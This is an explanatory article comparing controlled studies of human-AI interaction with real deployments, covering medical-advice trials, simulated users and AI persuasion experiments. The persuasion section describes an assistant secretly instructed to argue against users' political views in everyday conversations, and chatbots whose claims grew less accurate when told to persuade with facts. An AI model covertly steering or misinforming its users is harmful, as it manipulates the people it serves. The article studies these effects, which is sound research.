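# Do laboratory findings on human–AI interaction hold up in real deployments?

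## What is being compared

Research on human–AI interaction examines how people respond to chatbots, including whether a conversation changes their minds, whether they check an answer before acting on it, and how they react to a refusal. Much of the evidence comes from controlled studies, in which researchers set the task, choose the chatbot, and instruct and usually pay the participants. Companies and regulators then have to decide what the results imply for deployment, where people use a released product for their own purposes.

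The answer can depend heavily on which of these situations researchers study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 American voters. A single assigned conversation, in which a chatbot openly argued against a participant's view of an economic policy, moved opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use in which the chatbot slipped in such arguments where they fitted. The two results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but we need terms to distinguish them.

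Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache for three days. An older version of the chatbot would only have listed possible causes, but this one strongly advises her to ring her doctor. Does that advice make people more likely to ring?

### Five kinds of study

Researchers could take up the headache question in five ways, which run from the least like real use to the most.

| Kind of study | The headache question in this form | What it can show about cause | What it leaves open |
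|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | People read a finished exchange, with or without the urging, and state what they would do | The effect of the wording on stated intentions | How a live conversation would have gone, and what people would really do |
| Simulated user | A language model plays the person with the headache | The effect of the urging on the simulator | Whether any human being would respond that way |
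| Paid participant in a live chat | An adult receives a headache story, discusses it with a chatbot and chooses a course of action | The effect of the urging on people's choices in a set task | Whether they would have started the conversation, and what they would do with a real headache |
| Field experiment | A company gives the urging version to a random half of its users | The effect on people in, or close to, ordinary use | Why the effect is large or small |
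| Log study | Researchers search stored conversations for headaches and read what followed | Usually nothing firm | Whether the reply or the headache sent people to the doctor |

Studies closer to real use do not necessarily give stronger evidence about cause. Random assignment establishes cause because, if chance alone decides who sees the reply urging them to ring the doctor, the two groups differ at first only by luck, and a later difference too big for luck must come from the reply. Log studies lack random assignment. In stored conversations, the people with the worst headaches probably get the most urgent replies, and they would ring the doctor more often anyway.

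Logs are still the natural place to look for exposure, meaning how often, if at all, people in deployment encounter the situation being studied. A study that assigns its participants a topic cannot measure how often people would raise it themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting.

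Written scenarios give researchers the most control over what participants see, but participants don't have a real conversation. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) gives this trade-off as the reason for building a research platform with adjustable live chatbots. Screenshots and static prototypes cannot reproduce an open-ended exchange. Commercial chatbots allow one, but they change with every update and their replies vary, so it is hard to attribute a person's reaction to any one feature. Logs record the messages people send but little of the drafting and hesitation beforehand.

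Simulated users are cheap and can run without breaks, and developers now rely on them to test customer-service agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this practice by having 451 people do 165 airline and shopping tasks that a simulator normally performs. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to human users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made an error, they changed course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The people were paid participants playing a customer from a written brief, so the gap between a simulator and a real, annoyed customer could well be greater.

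*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so simply lowering the scores would not correct them.

Some studies pay real people to chat live with an AI. When the chat is part of an online questionnaire, the study is a survey experiment, and "laboratory" evidence about chatbots now includes such online studies. The researcher gives participants their reason for chatting. For example, a participant discusses a headache because the instructions mention one.

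In a field experiment, the situation being studied has to arise on its own, or nearly so. Economists reserve the term "natural field experiment" for the purest form, in which people go about their daily activities unaware of any study (List, 2026, *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*). The label "field" also covers studies whose participants know about them, such as the eight-week persuasion experiment with voters. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a medical trial that was close to ordinary practice. In 16 Kenyan clinics, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model's help and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the help and 2.0% of those whose officers did not, and the primary analysis found no significant difference. The result does not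 rule out a modest benefit, and by itself it does not show whether the officers ignored the help or already knew what the model could tell them.

Field experiments also have problems that laboratory experiments mostly avoid. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, note that some participants never receive the treatment they were randomly assigned, and some drop out before researchers can measure the outcome.

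### Validity, and the four things that can differ

A study has internal validity if its conclusion about cause and effect is correct for the people and conditions in it. It has external validity if that conclusion also holds for other people or conditions. Random assignment secures only internal validity. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that whether a result extends to a wider population depends on how the participants came to be in the study.

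To judge whether a finding holds somewhere else, we have to specify where. A headache study on a British survey panel might predict the behaviour of another British panel very well, but that of people typing to an AI at two in the morning rather badly. In a 1963 definition quoted in *External Validity* (2015), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley asked to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises. These four categories are still used, and each applies to the headache study.

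Study participants differ from the people who use deployed systems. Panel members have signed up to answer questions for money, and most do not have the problem, such as a headache, that would lead a real user to ask for help. Researchers can reweight a sample to match users' ages and incomes, but Coppock and Green note that unmeasured differences remain.

The treatment also differs, even when it has the same name. The urging may be the whole reply in the study, in wording the researchers polished, but only one sentence in the fourth paragraph of the product's reply, worded differently each time.

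The outcome measured can also differ. A study often asks participants to rate, a minute after the chat, how likely they are to ring a doctor, while the company wants to know how many rang that week.

Most of the remaining differences are in the setting. A participant has set time aside, has a reason to read carefully and knows that somebody is watching. The woman at home has a search engine, a sister who is a nurse, and work in the morning. Harrison and List (2004) suggest in *Field experiments* that a laboratory task may reduce the researcher's control if it is artificial to the person doing it. For example, someone with no headache has to imagine one, and the researcher can't control what they imagine.

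A representative sample gives only limited assurance that a laboratory finding will hold in deployment. List reports that Holzmeister and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of how research results vary and found that differences in design and analysis changed effects more than differences in population did. The review is not about chatbots, but there is no obvious reason why chatbots should be an exception.

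Each of the four differences could make the effect larger or smaller in the field. The urging could matter more to someone in real pain than to someone paid to imagine it, but a busy evening could make it matter less. A smaller effect in the field does not show that the laboratory result was wrong. List argues that the two designs estimate different quantities, which researchers then report under one name.

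### How big is an effect, and on whom?

If participants rate their likelihood of ringing the doctor from 1 to 7, the effect of the urging can be summarised as a difference between averages, say 4.3 with it and 4.0 without. To compare this with a study that used another scale, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. The 0.3-point difference is 0.2 SD if the SD is 1.5, but 0.3 SD if the SD is 1.0. A study whose participants' answers vary less can therefore report a larger effect even when the difference between averages is the same.

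The usual unit for a yes-or-no outcome is the percentage point. If the share of people who ring rises from 10% to 13%, that is an increase of three percentage points, or a relative increase of 30%. The relative figure is more likely to appear in a press release.

SDs can't be converted into points at a fixed rate, because the conversion depends on how many people are close to the cutoff between no and yes. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the set conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, or 21 points on a yes-or-no version of one question. The eight weeks of ordinary use had an effect of 0.034 SD, or 1 point, and the one-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The first effect is about ten times the second when measured in SDs and about twenty times when measured in points.

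The size of an effect also depends on whom the researchers count. Suppose the company moves 1,000 randomly chosen users to the urging version and leaves another 1,000 on the old one. Over the next month only 500 of the 1,000 mention a headache, so only 500 ever see the urging. The invented results look like this, on the assumption that chance has given both groups the same mix of people:

| | 500 people who mention a headache | 500 people who do not | All 1,000 |
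|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 65 ring a doctor (13%) | 35 ring (7%) | 100 ring (10%) |
| Urging version | 95 ring (19%) | 35 ring (7%) | 130 ring (13%) |

The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone assigned to the new version, including the 500 people the urging never reached, with everyone assigned to the old one. Here it is 13% minus 10%, or three percentage points. The complier effect is the estimated effect on people who received the treatment because of their assignment. Researchers calculate it by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the increase in the share of people reached due to assignment. Here that share rose from zero to one half, so the complier effect is 3 ÷ 0.5, or six percentage points.

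The division is valid only if the new version changes nothing for people who never see the urging, and if being assigned to it doesn't stop anyone who would otherwise have seen the urging from seeing it. If the new version were also slower and irritated everybody, for example, the result would be wrong.

Comparing the 500 people who saw the urging with the 500 in the same group who did not would overstate its effect. The difference is 19% minus 7%, or twelve points, which is twice the true effect. People who mention headaches mostly have them, and would ring more often even without the urging. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains that, in general, the people a treatment misses are unlikely to be a random selection.

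Three points is the relevant number for a company deciding whether to switch all its users to the new version, since about half of those users will not mention a headache either. Six points is the better guide to whether the urging works on people who see it in that form. Velez and colleagues did the equivalent division. Assignment had raised the share of people reached by about 50 percentage points, so their eight-week estimate rose from 0.034 to 0.068 SD, still far below the 0.36 SD of the set conversation. The division corrects for people the treatment missed, but not for the difference between a passing remark and a sustained argument.

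### The person and the model

When a laboratory result fails to appear in deployment, the users or the chatbot may have behaved differently from those in the study. Discussions of "real-world performance" often fail to distinguish these two causes, which require different evidence and different fixes.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, come close to measuring them separately. They wrote ten medical scenarios, including a headache caused by bleeding around the brain. When three language models from 2024 were given each full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 British adults played the patient and consulted the same models. The models named a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of these conversations, and participants included one in their final answer in fewer than 34.5% of cases.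 A comparison group that could use search engines or their own knowledge did better.

Part of the loss occurred before the models answered. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. More was lost afterwards, when participants failed to pick the right suggestion out of several. The models also made errors. Two people described the bleeding headache in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Simulated patients reached 60.7%, and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to people's. Newer models would do better alone, but only a study with people can show whether people would benefit more from using them.

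The model can also behave differently in a test than in a product, even with no user involved. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered identical prompts sent through the programming connection (API) that testers commonly use and through the chat window that the public uses. Across nine sets of test questions, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Changing the settings that outsiders can control did not reliably close the gap. Providers do not disclose exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so some of the gap may come from comparing different models.

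In deployment simulation, a company replays past conversations with an unreleased model. This can only help answer the question about the model, because the human's messages are already written. In the case of the woman with the headache, an update might have removed the chatbot's advice, or she might have read the advice and gone to bed anyway. The chatbot's stored replies would show whether the advice was missing, but finding out whether she went to bed would require a record of what she did next.

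## How to read a controlled study: what stood in for real use

The people, treatment, outcome and setting of a study can all differ from those of a released product, so it helps to write down each one before deciding how far a result applies outside the study. These details are mostly in a paper's methods section and seldom in the press coverage. A University of Oxford team led the medical-advice trial by Bean and colleagues, whose details are below.

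| | In the trial | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,298 English-speaking adults from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, chosen to resemble the UK population | People who have a symptom and have decided to ask a chatbot about it |
| Task and pay | Imagine having the illness in a written case, send the chatbot at least one message, choose one of five courses of action from self-care to an ambulance, and name the relevant conditions, for £2.25 | Decide what to do about a symptom, or just find out what it might be |
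| System | GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ on a research chat page, between August and October 2024 | Whatever version the company is running that day |
| Outcome counted | Whether the chosen action matched the one three doctors had agreed on, and whether any condition named was on a list from four other doctors | What the person did next, and how the illness turned out |

These substitutions are defensible. The researchers used invented cases, for instance, to avoid putting anyone at risk. But each substitution could change the result, and other studies give some idea of how.

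In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked through cases with or without a language model. Those with the model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. The Oxford participants got no such benefit. The students' medical training could explain the difference, but so could the cases. One of the students' cases was granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, which nobody without the model diagnosed correctly. The Oxford cases were common conditions that people could look up on the health service's website. A chatbot can help more when people would otherwise have no idea of the diagnosis.

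The task matters because a participant with an invented headache loses nothing by choosing wrongly. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle health conversations, acknowledges that its simulated scenarios lowered the stakes and may have dampened people's emotions. Bean and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation about urgency and stress. Neither study can show which way this biases its results. A frightened person might describe every symptom, or fix on one and leave out the rest.

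### What the researchers counted

The choice of outcome measure can change a study's result even when the medical facts stay the same and no human participant is involved. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's health chatbot written cases and had it pick a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The paper drew attention for finding that the chatbot rated 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers) as less urgent than they were. The 64 answers came from 16 variations on each of four cases, two about asthma and two about a diabetic emergency.

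Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six newer models on the basic version of those four cases. With the original instructions, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the figure rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but required a single-letter answer, it was 21%.

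Every prose answer that counted as a failure recommended care the same day, which the scorers recorded as "within 24–48 hours". Many added that the patient should go straight to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high blood sugar reading. The models may still have given less urgent advice in prose, because they answered afresh in each format. Prose looked better on an asthma case the researchers had devised themselves, where three of five models recommended emergency care in all 25 of their prose answers but in no more than six of 25 when they had to give a letter. Before quoting a failure rate from a test like this, a reader should check how many cases it is based on and what form the answers took.

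Participants' opinions are also an incomplete measure of how well an AI system works. Barr (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared a chatbot designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment with a plain one built on the same model. The 802 American adults in the study rated the designed version higher, and so did clinicians who did not know which version they were reading. But the two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated, so a conversation that the participant liked was not reliably one that a clinician thought was good. User preference and expert preference are therefore separate findings, even when both favor the same system.

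### Reading a chat and having one

In many studies of trust in chatbots, participants never interact with one. In the four experiments in *Who is more trustworthy?*, for example, participants looked at screenshots of a medical triage conversation with either an AI or a human doctor and then filled in questionnaires.

Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Vignettes or Bots*, tested whether such results carry over to live conversation. They divided participants among eight groups; some read a written scenario and others talked to a working chatbot. The groups also differed in whether the chatbot had small human touches, such as a human name and the moving dots that suggest someone is typing. These touches made the chatbot seem significantly more human in the written scenarios but had no detectable effect in the live conversations.

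A plausible reason is that a name and typing dots are among the few things to notice in a screenshot, whereas in a live exchange people can judge the chatbot by its replies. The experiment does not establish this explanation, and it could have missed a small effect. It also measured only how human the chatbot seemed, and effects on whether people trust it or follow its recommendations might differ. Even so, a scenario study alone is not enough reason for a product team to adopt a typing indicator, and the same doubt applies to any finding about a small design feature that participants only read about. Scenario studies are more reliable when people in deployment will also encounter the feature as text and without a conversation, as with a notice on a sign-up page.

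### The model alone and the model with a person

Live conversation made a much larger difference in the Oxford trial. The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. About 26 percentage points of the drop arose because the models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversation, and at least 34 more arose between the model's suggestion and the participant's answer.

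The earlier loss began with what people typed. In the close-read sample, 16 participants sent an incomplete first message, and only seven of them supplied more symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how the model could respond. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's first words and a written-up case the "preformulation gap". A written case gives the history and timing because a doctor has already decided that they matter, whereas a person at home has to work out what to mention.

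Small differences in wording led to opposite advice in the two conversations about a headache caused by bleeding. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes both participants. The one who had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" got the correct advice, while the one with a "terrible headache" was told to lie down. Doctors treat a sudden onset as a warning sign, so the first message contained more information. But both participants also reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and a doctor would at least have asked how the headache started.

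The later loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

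People in the comparison group, most of whom used a search engine or went straight to a health website, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do about the illness. On their own, the models chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, against fewer than 44.2% for participants using them. The popular summary of the trial, that the models contain medical knowledge but people can't get it out, fits the naming of illnesses well but fits decisions such as whether to call an ambulance rather badly, because the models contained less of the knowledge needed for them.

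Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions matched to a case when participants using them scored below 20% on the case itself. The simulated patients did better than people on both outcomes and were far too consistent. There were ten runs for each of the 30 combinations of model and case. In 26 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas the human participants disagreed with one another.

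Much stronger models have since replaced the three from 2024, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current ones. A better model might well reduce the earlier loss by asking better questions. It might also help people choose among its suggestions by making fewer wrong ones, but that is less clear.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest newer evidence. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four were set up to ask follow-up questions. A chatbot was counted as correct if its five suggestions included the participant's actual diagnosis. On average, the four that asked follow-up questions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Those that covered the standard questions of a medical history were correct in 77.5% of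 cases, and those free to choose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that changing a chatbot's instructions alone can reverse at least part of the loss seen in the Oxford trial.

The 77.5% should be compared with the 66% to 73% of conversations in the Oxford trial in which the model mentioned a relevant condition. By that comparison the newer result is only a little better, and the studies also differed in the illnesses and the number of suggestions. Breda and colleagues describe the Oxford result as a fall in the AI's diagnostic accuracy to 34.5%, but that number is the share of participants' own answers that were right. The 77.5% doesn't include what Fitbit users concluded from their five suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether users still miss correct suggestions when they reach their own conclusions.

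### Simulated users and real ones

Other studies besides the Oxford trial have compared simulated users with people. In one, Zhou and colleagues used airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test. The AI agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Differences in conversational style may partly explain the gap. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from a GPT-4o simulator, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of the simulator's.

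Simulators' ratings of the service were also a poor guide to people's ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did for seeming human, and also gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. τ-bench's automatic scoring, which checks whether the booking or order database ends up in the right state, also disagreed with people, who considered 71% of the interactions it marked as failures to be successful. A τ-bench score can therefore differ from human experience because of the simulated customer or the automatic scoring, and replacing the simulator with people fixes only the first problem.

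Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator behave more like a person by giving it a prompt based on their own findings. Across 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds.

That study covered only customer service, and its participants were playing a part. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with people who had used a chatbot for their own reasons. They took real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and gave each simulator the goal of a real user who had wanted help with code or writing. A language model then described each user's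 behaviour, such as giving background at the start or replying with corrections. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and measured how differently real and simulated users were distributed across them, with zero meaning the distributions were identical.

Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. Larger models were not consistently closer to real users, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than a 70-billion-parameter one. The overall ranking is also an unreliable guide to choosing a simulator. Humanlm-opinion, a small model trained to simulate users, nearly tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding but scored only 46.9 out of 100 for resemblance to people in the τ-bench study, where the best simulator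 scored 76.0. It may imitate ordinary chat users well but follow a customer's brief poorly.

Someone testing a new feature usually cares more about whether simulated users react to it as people would than about whether they are lifelike overall. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines one such reaction, pushback, which means disputing what the chatbot wrote or insisting on one's own position. Huang took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion, and had several models write the user's next message.

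| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Luna pushes back about twice as often as real users overall, and its rate does not change with how argumentative the chatbot is. A developer using Luna to test whether a more argumentative chatbot provokes more resistance would conclude that it doesn't. Sonnet and Opus would be better choices for that question because, although they push back even more often than Luna, the change in their rates is closer to the change among real users. Luna's pushback depends mostly on whether the chatbot is right. In one conversation, a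 user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken.

The table supports only rough comparisons. The Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, language models did all the labelling, and the users whom the chatbot challenged were not chosen at random. The result also depends on how pushback is defined. After a challenge, Luna often wrote messages like "I meant...", and if all of these count as pushback, the gap between Luna and real users disappears. Huang had Claude read 40 of these messages, and it classed about half as the user insisting on the same point in different words. If only that half counts, the gap is smaller but remains.

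A standard correction would be hard to apply because simulators err in different directions. In customer service they were too agreeable, but when real users had stated an opinion, most of the simulators argued more than the users did. A developer therefore has to compare the simulator being used with people on the specific reaction being studied. Calming techniques that researchers have tried only on simulated customers need the same check.

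### Questions to put to a study

These questions cover most of what can go wrong when someone applies a study's result to a product. The answers are for the *SymptomAI* study, which is much closer to ordinary use than the Oxford trial but still leaves much unresolved.

1. Who took part, and how did they get there? They were American Fitbit users who accepted an invitation in the app. About 40,000 enrolled, 13,917 finished a conversation, and 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a clinician. The accuracy figures depend on that last group, all of whom had sought professional care. A separate sample of 1,509 people from a general survey panel gave similar accuracy, so owning a fitness tracker probably isn't the explanation.

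2. What did the researchers ask of them, and what was at stake? Participants described symptoms they really had, without pay. The consent form explained that this was research and not medical care, which may have put off people who were seriously worried.

3. Which system did they use? The user-led chatbot was Gemini 2.0 Flash with instructions to stick to health and list possible diagnoses. Newer models may ask more questions unprompted. In the triage tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of prose answers included at least one.

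4. Whose answer counted, and against what standard? The chatbot's list of five counted, and the standard was the diagnosis that participants remembered and reported. Some will have got it wrong, and so will some of their doctors.

5. What was the comparison? Random assignment makes the comparison between the five chatbots sound. *SymptomAI* also beat clinicians, but they had to work from its transcripts and couldn't ask questions of their own. Nobody was assigned to a search engine or to no help at all, so the study cannot show that people are better off with the chatbot.

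6. Which step of real use is missing? People outside a study might not sit through several rounds of questions before getting an answer, and the many who enrolled without finishing a conversation are a reason to check. Nor do we know whether participants believed the right suggestion or acted on it. A company could reasonably use this study to choose an interviewing chatbot over a user-led one. It could not use it to promise that a woman with a bleeding headache will go to hospital.

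## Persuasion in set conversations and in ordinary use

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from studies that pay people to talk with a chatbot that tries to change their mind about issues such as immigration or the minimum wage. Few people open a chatbot hoping for that, whereas they bring it medical questions because they want an answer.

### What the survey experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with British adults from Prolific and collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them toward one side, and then rated the statement again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

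The average effect was 9.4 points on a scale of agreement, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These points measure how far people's agreement shifted, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. With GPT-4.5, conversation was 52% more persuasive. When the researchers recontacted participants in the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

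Models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence. They moved people 10.6 points with that instruction, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be persuasive. Their claims also became less reliable, with one version of GPT-4o making accurate claims 62% of the time when told to supply facts and 78% under other instructions. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point.

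Opinions of well-known candidates moved less. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris supporters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump model, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. The shifts seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, before the 2025 elections there, people moved about ten points towards the candidate they liked less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the American effect remained after a month. Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have put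 some of them on their guard, and others may have moved because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with the kind of advertisements campaigns already buy, in an experiment with 12,988 people. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6% of people and an advertisement moved 5.9%, but the advertisement figure is an adjusted result from an earlier study, because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. Instructing the chatbots to use facts made no difference overall and made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the instruction's success in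 the British experiments may not carry over to other models.

The video's result is a reason for caution about all these numbers. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of real political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. A vote is harder to change than an opinion on tuition fees, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference between their estimate and the video's effect. People in a survey watch the advertisement to the end and read the chatbot's arguments because the researchers are paying them. The comparison therefore shows which is more persuasive once it has someone's attention, but not which would get that attention outside a survey.

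### From changed opinions to signed petitions

All the results so far are opinions people reported minutes after a chat. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions, which are closer to what campaigners want. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults had either a conversation with a model meant to persuade them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of mother pigs, or one about a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted them. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also led people to give about eight pence more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

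Effects on attitudes did not predict effects on action. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the increase in support for the petition and the signatures produced was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation because it compared so few strategies and their effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 points. A more convincing result is that giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others.

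The two effects also occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. A developer that ranks models by how far they shift opinions, as a persuasion test in a company's safety framework might, could therefore misjudge which ones would move the most people to act. Signing a petition is a small act, though, and these participants could sign within minutes of the chat, during a paid session.

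### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

None of this evidence shows what would happen if a company quietly slanted an assistant that people use for recipes and spreadsheets. To find out, Velez and colleagues built an assistant and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had web search, voice and file uploads, and could import people's preferences from another chatbot. Participants used it for four weeks for paid tasks such as planning a trip, so that it would be familiar before the researchers slanted it.

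The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. For a second group of 1,422, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The instruction limited the argument to one or two sentences per conversation and allowed it only when the conversation had already turned to a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty. The remaining 632 used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

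Basic income was meant to be an easy case because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the hidden-instruction group to see it mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then changed the platform for all three groups, first adding an economics story to the daily news digest and a week later putting suggested conversations about money on the home page. By the end, 60% of the hidden-instruction group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

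The effect of these eight weeks was 0.034 SD, with a margin of error running from about zero to 0.069, compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect. On the yes-or-no question of whether to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the effect was 1 percentage point for the eight weeks and 21 points for the single conversation.

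The open conversation moved these voters 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of its range. The British experiments found an average shift of 9% of their scale, and 15% among people who had initially disagreed. The usual laboratory result therefore appeared in the same group of people on whom the hidden arguments had almost no effect, so these voters were not simply stubborn.

### Where the effect went

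The most obvious explanation, that the argument never reached many people, can account for only part of the gap. Assignment to the hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. (This is lower than the 60% who saw a mention because the assistant sometimes brought up basic income without taking that side.) If each of those people had moved as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

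The complier effect of 0.068 SD supports the same conclusion, since it is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The tenfold gap is therefore a factor of about two, because some people never encountered the argument, multiplied by a factor of about five, because the argument had less effect on those who did. The second factor is uncertain because the margin of error on the complier effect runs from zero to 0.136 SD, but even at the top of that range the factor would be more than two and a half. The first factor would presumably be larger in a commercial product, where nobody pays users to have ten conversations a week.

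Velez and colleagues also ran two smaller tests before the main experiment, and these help to narrow down what made the hidden argument weak.

| What the chatbot did | Who talked to it | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued about basic income in one set conversation | A paid survey panel, before launch | 0.56 with DeepSeek, 0.82 with Claude |
| Argued openly about basic income in one set conversation | The voters, in the final survey | 0.36 |
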